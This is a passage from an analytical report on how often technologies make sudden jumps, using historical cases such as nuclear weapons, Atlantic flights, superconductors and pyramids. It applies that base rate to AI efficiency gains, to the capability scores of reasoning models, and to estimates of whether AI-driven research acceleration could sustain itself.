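| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Large and robust |
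|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

Only ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. For instance, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set speed records for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year. These jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points but supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Two years earlier, AI Impacts had called the base rate "extremely low".

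The cases below cover five of the ten events. The other five are the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship; the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic (1858 and 1866); the George Washington Bridge in New York; and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram rose roughly fourfold, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945, the atomic bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. The earlier rate was one doubling every 500 years, so the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses different data points for the earlier trend and estimates that the jump equaled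 around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The bomb was so far ahead because it used a different source of energy. Chemical explosives release the energy in the bonds between atoms, and nuclear weapons release the energy inside the nucleus. Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear energy per kilogram is typically about a hundred thousand times higher. Even the weakest nuclear source on her list holds about a thousand times as much as the strongest chemical one, with nothing in between. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first fails here, because there was no slightly weaker energy source to build one from. AI Impacts thinks this gap explains the jump better than the chain reaction does, although people usually compare self-improving AI to the chain reaction.

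Money also mattered. Physicists discovered fission shortly before World War II, and the US then spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

The first atomic bombs may not have made explosive power any cheaper. In 2014 prices, each additional bomb of the Fat Man type cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 per ton. With the cost of the Manhattan Project included, the first nine bombs averaged $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, and it favors TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. Nuclear weapons became cheaper later, and a US plan from 2013 works out at about $400 per ton, some 40 times cheaper than in 1946. But much of the weapon's importance came from allowing one aircraft to destroy a city, which cost per ton doesn't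 measure.

### Atlantic flights and missiles

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. At the rate ships had been getting faster, they would have needed more than 350 years to reach that speed.

This jump reflected 16 years of steady improvement in aircraft, not a sudden advance. Planes couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by about 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. By the time planes could make the crossing, they were much faster, so the record jumped in one day.

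Missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record speed for a crossing was then roughly 290 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break it by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7 reached about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to some 500 years of earlier progress. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds rise faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump.

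Flight also sped up progress. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose by about 0.2 knots a year in the 35 years before 1919, then by 7 knots a year until 1945, when a Lockheed Constellation reached 288 knots.

AI could cross thresholds of this kind. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to be good enough at every part of driving before they can replace drivers. By then they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when the cars spread. But the group argues that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them, which spreads out the gains. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. This argument depends on the partial version being useful, and a plane with half the range needed to cross the Atlantic was no use to anyone who wanted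 to fly across non-stop.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Researchers then found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 K a year. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much above 30 K.

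In 1986, two researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen instead of metal alloys and found one that superconducted at 35 K. A related ceramic reached 93 K the next year. That gain of 58 K would have taken 141 years at the old rate instead of one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as a jump of 140 years.

The same page gives the rate of progress afterwards as 5.7 K a year, about 14 times faster than before, but that progress was uneven. The record rose 90 K in the first two years after the breakthrough, reaching about 125 K by 1988. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) then shows a plateau of 27 years. At normal pressure, a record of 133 K stood from 1993 until researchers in Texas reached 151 K, according to Sabine's Newsletter. The record at normal pressure has therefore risen only about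 26 K since 1988.

### The pyramids

According to the records Grace used, the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then, around 2650 BC, Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall. At the earlier percentage growth rate, that increase would have taken about 11,500 years. Over roughly the next century, four more pyramids broke the record, the last reaching 146.5 metres.

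Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The Eiffel Tower, in 1889, was the first structure to exceed the pyramid's height by more than a fifth. A forecaster who extended the trend in height across the five pyramids would have been wrong for thousands of years.

### Jumps and changes in growth rate

In the dispute about compounding, the growth rate after a jump matters more than the jump itself, because a lasting rise in the rate eventually outweighs any one-off gain.

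Grace found that jumps and changes in growth rate tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The table lists some of the largest changes.

| Trend | Development | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | New ceramics, 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |
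| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes in 1943, later lasers | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Flight speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years |

If the link is real, a jump in AI would be a warning that faster progress may follow. But Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and the method may create part of it. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only at the third data point. Suppose a measure that had gained one unit a year starts to gain 20. One year later, it has made 20 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts would record a 19-year jump, even though progress has only sped up.

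Measuring jumps in years of progress at the new rate is one way to separate real jumps from this effect. The superconductor jump equaled about ten years of progress even at the new rate of 5.7 K a year, so it was a real jump as well as the start of faster progress. The 1956 flight speed record equaled 19 years of progress at the old rate but only two or three at the new one, so it was mostly the start of faster progress.

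Growth rates in single technologies do change. This counts against the view that breakthroughs only keep an existing trend going, at least below the level of the whole economy. It gives much less support to the idea that returns compound. Better superconductors, for example, didn't help anyone find still better ones. Progress followed an S-curve, speeding up because the new ceramics gave researchers many untested materials to try and slowing once they had tried the promising ones.

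Fast periods also tended to end. AI Impacts found 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus across 11 measures of technology. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, and the plateaus lasted 21. Lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and then the record didn't change for 19 years. The group identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and several of them fall in the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Even so, the pattern is a reason to doubt that faster progress after a breakthrough will last for decades.

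### Why the base rate is probably too high

AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. The group collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward, and studied those with usable data. It regards its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The researchers covered some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

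Jumps were also more common in trends that followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. According to Grace, these 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that followed a product's overall performance had a large jump.

A likely reason is that engineers can push one feature very far by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun could not target anything smaller than a city. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. In AI, a score on one test is like a single feature, while an index that combines many tests, such as the ECI, is closer to overall performance. This evidence suggests that a large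 jump is much less likely in the index than in a single test score.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of Royal Navy ships, which stand in for all ships in this calculation, had been growing faster than exponentially. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that accelerating trend, and the Royal Navy's own ships show no jumps relative to it. Someone who already expects AI progress to accelerate should therefore count fewer future advances as jumps.

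The same ships show why it is risky to extrapolate an accelerating curve. Extending the trend in their size gave infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. But as Grace understands it, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

Several of the jumps, including the *Great Eastern* and perhaps the Paris Gun, came from unusual spending rather than a new idea. The Paris Gun may have been feasible earlier but not worth building. Such a jump is harder to produce in AI because developers already spend so much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who now spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend $9.5 trillion to get ten years ahead.

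Finally, the count leaves out technologies that start from zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a scooter brand that went from no scooters to one on its first day of production, which is more progress than in all of earlier history. AI systems sometimes gain abilities that no earlier system had, and the base rate doesn't cover these cases. The group argues that this rarely matters, because an important new ability should also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as how much profit a company can make from given resources. That seems right for abilities that people use quickly, but a broad measure could miss a dangerous ability that nobody had used yet.

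### Sempere's less selective list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not picked them for their jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which would mean that about 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point. AI Impacts found such jumps in 32% of the trends it studied.

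A member of the AI Impacts team checked Sempere's guess of a third against the group's own results. The group had studied eight of the technologies on his list and found large, robust jumps in three, which is close. Eight cases are very few, though, and some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate trends, so a jump somewhere in robotics is more likely than a jump in any particular trend within it.

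Sempere's judgements are also open to question. He counted transistors as a big jump because of a type invented in 1959 that engineers could later make extremely small. Critics replied that this type was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that computing power per dollar improved at nearly the same rate before and after.

Sempere calculated that the technologies that jumped took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He inferred that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying this by his estimate that roughly a tenth of technologies jump gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is partly luck, because when he counted from the first mention of each technology instead, the average wait was over a thousand years, which would make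 the chance about ten times lower.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30%, and his estimate of the yearly chance, assuming one will happen, to 2%. Together these imply a chance of about 5% over ten years. He says he relied on his experience as a forecaster rather than a principled method.

### Jumps in algorithms

Most of these cases involve physical objects, but AI progress depends heavily on software. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) provides a closer comparison. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list.

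They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a list of a million items, a method that compares every item with every other takes about a trillion steps, while one that goes through the list once takes about a million. Replacing the first method with the second is a million-fold improvement.

Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because researchers found practical methods for problems that had been impossible to solve at any useful size. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of the families improved faster than computer hardware did.

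Hardware got faster smoothly, but Sherry and Thompson describe the improvements in algorithms as "large, but infrequent". One problem in their data is finding the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about 10^18 steps for a million numbers. Within two years, researchers had cut this to 10^12 and then to about 20 million. In 1982, a new method brought it down to a million, a trillion-fold improvement in five years. That is about as low as the count can go, because any method has to read each number at least once.

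Sherry and Thompson also estimate how often such jumps happen. An algorithm whose number of steps grows with the cube of the problem's size had a 1.55% chance per year of improving so that the number grows with the square. An algorithm already at the square had a 0.5% chance per year of improving to a direct proportion. For a problem with a million items, either improvement is a million-fold gain, and the chance of it happening within ten years was about 14% in the first case and 5% in the second.

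These rates are far higher than 0.1% a year, and Sherry and Thompson didn't choose algorithm families because they had jumped. But their measure makes progress look jumpier than it is, because it counts only improvements that change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. It leaves out, for example, tuning that makes a method 30% faster every year.

The survey also covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer to a precisely defined problem. Training a neural network searches for a good approximate answer, so the survey excludes the methods behind today's AI. As Genewein and colleagues noted, most past efficiency gains in AI came from many small changes. Sherry and Thompson's results show that software can improve in large jumps, but they are a poor guide to how often AI training will do so.

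They also found that progress slowed. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the known ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been the best possible, and others may have run out of easy improvements. Researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, in which case part of the slowdown reflects a change of interest rather than diminishing returns.

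### What the base rate means for AI

At a rate of 0.1% a year, a single trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in ten years. Pooling all the years in the data lowers the rate to about 0.02% a year, or 0.2% per decade, but it gives each of the thousands of years with poor ancient records as much weight as a modern year.

AI has many measures, and a jump in any important one could matter. If 20 independent measures each had a 1% chance of jumping in a given decade, the chance of at least one jump in that decade would be 18%. Measures of AI tend to rise together, so the real figure should be lower.

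Counting by data points gives a different answer. If 1.4% of new records are large jumps and AI developers set ten records a year on some measure, the chance of at least one large jump in ten years is 76%. This estimate is far too high, because AI records can come weeks apart, while records for bridges or ships often come years or decades apart, so each one reflects more progress.

For many forecasts, the most useful figure is the share of progress that came in jumps. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arrived in a large, robust jump at around 14%. A forecaster estimating the chance that AI will suddenly rather than gradually reach a particular level, such as the ability to do a month of research unaided, could start from 14% and go lower, because the trends behind that figure were unusually jumpy.

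All these figures use a century of earlier progress as the standard, which is much higher in a fast-moving field. The table shows how large an improvement must be to equal ten or a hundred years of progress at different rates.

| Trend | Earlier rate | Ten years' progress | A century's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest structure before Djoser | 2.6-fold in 7,000 years | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Explosive power before 1945 | 4-fold in 1,000 years | 1.4% | 15% |
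| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold a year | 58-fold | about 4 × 10^17-fold |
| AI algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 9,500-fold | about 6 × 10^39-fold |

Before the pyramids, a structure 18 centimetres taller than the previous tallest would have been a century ahead of the trend. An explosive 15% stronger than the last would also have been a century ahead. In AI, a 15% improvement equals about two months of progress. Even a million-fold improvement in an algorithm equals only about 40 years of Moore's law, at one doubling every two years.

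Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts studied had a jump of ten years or more, which shows how high that standard is. AlexNet, a neural network that made an important advance in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend covered just two years. Grace found that the ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

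The estimate of a 1% chance per decade therefore applies to jumps much larger than most people in the AI debate have in mind. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals only about a year of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' method wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump, so its base rate doesn't measure how likely such a gain is.

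## How much of AI's progress has come in jumps

AI Impacts' data on chess programs and image labelling end before language models became dominant in AI. Since then, researchers have measured how much the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality has fallen, and how fast the best models' scores have risen. Both records can show whether progress came from a few breakthroughs or many small gains.

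### Two changes behind most of the efficiency gains

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This total doesn't show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for it by measuring individual improvements. They ran tests called ablations, in which they changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well.

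Most of the components improved training efficiency less than twofold, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the small model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold to explain.

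Much of the gap closed when Gundlach and colleagues looked at larger models. Before 2017, the LSTM was a standard design for language models. It reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, and today's language models are built on it. Gundlach's team trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted the usual scaling law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute, to the part of the error that training can remove. The exponent b was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

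With those exponents, an improvement that requires ten times as much computation for an LSTM requires about 5.3 times as much for a transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. In the experiments, it grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, it reaches 352-fold.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new balance between a model's size and its training data. An influential 2020 analysis concluded that developers should put most of any extra computation into bigger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

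Because these gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that small changes supplied about an eighth of the efficiency doublings they could account for. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes.

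The total is much less certain than the shares. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the team extrapolated to runs using roughly 100,000 times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

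Even if Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain is correct, and the part that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't explain came entirely from small changes, the transformer would still account for 59% of the doublings. The biggest gap in Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is that they ran no experiments on training data. One study they cite claims a tenfold gain from a single improved dataset, though most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

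### A breakthrough whose gains arrived gradually

The transformer appeared in 2017, but most of its benefit came later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and Ho and colleagues estimate it at 60-fold. The advantage then grew because developers kept training larger models, and the computation used for notable models rose about 4.1-fold a year. One invention can therefore produce years of steady improvement, so a smooth trend in efficiency is poor evidence of many inventions.

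By rough arithmetic, the transformer may well have passed AI Impacts' ten-year mark for a moderate jump. A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the transformer's 60-fold gain equals about four and a half years of progress. But that rate includes the transformer itself. Taking the transformer out of Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves a 9.5-fold gain in eleven years, or about 23% a year, and at that rate a 60-fold gain equals 20 years of progress. This estimate assumes that developers got the whole 60-fold gain at once in 2017, which is doubtful because they were still learning how to train transformers.

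A breakthrough of this kind is also hard to recognise early. Researchers test new ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, and at small scale the transformer's advantage was modest. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain disagree

The earliest estimate, from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), is that the computation needed to match AlexNet at labelling images fell 44-fold in seven years. The paper also cites an older survey by Grace, which found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

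Whitfill (2025) argues that Ho and colleagues' total may be about ten times too high. Models trained with more computation also tend to use better algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate when comparing published models. The table shows the yearly rate calculated from each total.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
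| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues (matching GPT-2) | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |

Ho and colleagues' estimate is usually quoted as 2.83-fold a year, or a doubling every eight months. At that pace, a 22,000-fold gain would take less than ten years, so the quoted rate doesn't quite fit the eleven-year period. The difference from Gundlach and colleagues is smaller than comparing 2.83 with 2.1 suggests.

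The five estimates each cover only the first phase of language-model training or a single image task, so they leave out much of what developers have done recently. Estimates for the whole development process are higher, such as the tenfold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Reasoning models account for part of the difference. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, although these models cost much more to run.

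The choice of comparison matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of growing size rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, a yearly gain of zero. Both figures describe the same models, and no new invention separates one model from the next. Progress measured against an old method could therefore look rapid indefinitely, even if today's developers never got any better at training models.

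The gain from better algorithms also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for very small models, a decade of better algorithms may have made training only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

A yearly rate therefore means little without a task, a scale and a baseline. Tadepalli says published estimates differ by about a factor of ten, and in his model this is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration.

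### How far ahead the first reasoning models were

Efficiency estimates can't show whether capability itself jumped. The most likely recent jump is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. The figures below are this report's calculations from a table of scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, not Epoch's own findings.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the ECI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130.0, a gain of 3.0 points a year. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview at 135.8 and o1-mini at 136.6. The 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini would have taken 2.2 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' method subtracts the 12 weeks that had passed, which makes the jump about two years for o1-mini and 1.7 years for o1-preview.

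Even that probably overstates the jump, because the trend starts with GPT-4. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that it led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. The trend therefore covers an unusually slow stretch. The table shows how the size of the jump changes with the rate used.

| Rate used | Points per year | Size of o1-mini's jump |
|---|---|---|
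| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2 years |
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6.4 | 10 months |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8.3 | 7 months |
| Epoch's trend for reasoning models | 14 | 3 months |

o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to be ten years ahead at even the slowest of these rates. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to reach that score, in April 2026.

The full version of o1 followed in December 2024 with a score of 142.7. If that release counts as part of the same event, the index rose 12.7 points in six months, or 3.7 years' worth at the slowest rate and about one year's worth at 8.3 points a year. About 35% of the index's rise between March 2023 and June 2026 came in those six months, which made up 15% of the period.

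Progress since then has come in smaller steps. The next 11 record models gained 1.8 points each on average, about six or seven weeks of progress at the current rate. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Progress on a measure like this will always be somewhat uneven, because a company may work on a model for months and then release all of the improvement on one day.

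METR's time horizon shows no jump in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. In the figures Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 18.7 minutes, which is growth of about 2.7-fold a year. Extending that trend to o1-preview's release gives 23 minutes, and its measured horizon was 22. METR's range for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes, so noise could hide a modest jump. Still, a major advance should ideally show up on more than one measure.

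### Why single tests make progress look sudden

Scores on a single test can leap even when ability rises steadily. Epoch uses a standard formula from exam research to combine tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose every question on an invented test has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.4, and the best model's ability rises by 7 points every six months, as the ECI now does.

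| Time | Ability | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 136 | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 143 | 6% |
| 1 year | 150 | 50% |
| 18 months | 157 | 94% |
| 2 years | 164 | 99.6% |

Ability grew at a steady pace throughout, but the score goes from 6% to 94% in a year and then hardly moves, which looks like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. A test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions would rise more gradually, and an index that combines many tests is smoother still.

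New tests are especially prone to this pattern. Their designers usually want questions that current models can't answer, so scores start near zero and climb quickly once models reach the right level. The forum post *General capability* argues that a small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. It argues that the same problem affects the ECI, because the spacing of its scores depends on modelling assumptions, just as the difference in ability between IQs of 85 and 100 needn't equal the difference between 115 and 130. The estimates above, in years of progress, have the same uncertainty.

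### Faster growth since 2024

The change in growth rate is more important than the jump, and the evidence for it is better. Epoch's first analysis fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record scores and found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024. The data favour this bend over a single straight line by a factor of about six. The 90% range for the new rate is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

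Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more strictly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checking how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models' trend. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so the data can't rule out that growth is still speeding up.

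The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch says developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

Epoch warns that the three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

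### What reasoning models can take credit for

The timing seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, because Epoch's 90% range for the date of the change, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first one came out.

But this is weak evidence, because Epoch's first method required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump followed by faster growth, connected lines can't show the jump and have to bend earlier instead. Epoch's later analysis fitted the two groups separately. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A connected fit could therefore put the change months before September even if reasoning models caused all of it.

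A problem with dates may have added to the effect. Epoch's first analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. In the later table, the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7.

A better reason for doubt is that progress also sped up among models without reasoning. Their record score rose by 3.0 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Something besides reasoning must have helped, such as better data or training methods. Part of the speedup could still be an indirect effect of reasoning models, if developers used their output to train the others.

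Over the same few months, developers also began using more computation when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning in training, and Epoch doesn't claim to separate the effects of these changes from those of reasoning itself. The general rise in spending is a weaker explanation for the speedup, because training computation had already been growing about fourfold a year for a decade. Steady growth in an input can keep progress going, but it doesn't explain why progress suddenly got faster.

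Reinforcement learning is different because the computation used for it started from a low level. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 10% as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3, released in April 2025, as for the first phase of its training. A slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 three months later implied 100%, though Epoch thinks the true figure was lower. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies the computation for reinforcement learning by ten but raises total training computation only 1.8-fold. The next tenfold increase would raise the total 5.5-fold. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain that fades as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total.

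The speed-up hadn't faded by mid-2026. The 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, lie close to a straight line that rises 14 points a year on the ECI. On that scale, progress seems to have moved to a new steady rate rather than continuing to accelerate.

One later estimate suggests a further change. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't check those models, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

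## How strong the compounding is now

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled is consistent with a strong feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI assistance could raise research output once and leave progress at a new steady rate. Several groups have estimated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. Some estimates apply to research as it is today, and others to a future in which AI systems do all the research.

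### If AI systems did all the research

Estimates of r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, apply to a future in which research is fully automated. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central values of about 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli's list of published estimates includes two of these, 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09), along with an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

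Chan and colleagues infer that if r stayed constant, progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. Jones's equation shows how much this depends on r. The table assumes that efficiency initially triples each year, that r never falls and that AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work. The last row uses Tadepalli's central estimate.

| r | Time until the pace is ten times higher | Total gain in efficiency by then |
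|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models) | 1.7 years | 130-fold |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 4 years | 70,000-fold |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 12.5 years | about 2 × 10^15-fold |

The figure from Chan and colleagues fits the estimate for language models. With the other two values, reaching a tenfold pace would take much longer, and software would have to improve so much on the same chips that it might reach its ceiling first. Progress would accelerate under all three values, since each is above 1, but the decade would go very differently depending on which is right.

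These estimates also come from years when companies kept buying more chips, and they are weak evidence about the present, when AI systems can't yet replace human researchers.

### How much one more ECI point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

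They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and computing power for experiments, have each tripled every year, so efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. To link efficiency to capability, they compare the ECI scores of different models with the computation used to train them. Tripling the computation adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling efficiency adds the same amount.

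The loop therefore sustains itself if 7 more points on the ECI are enough to triple research effort again, which takes a rise of about 15% per point with continuous compounding. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

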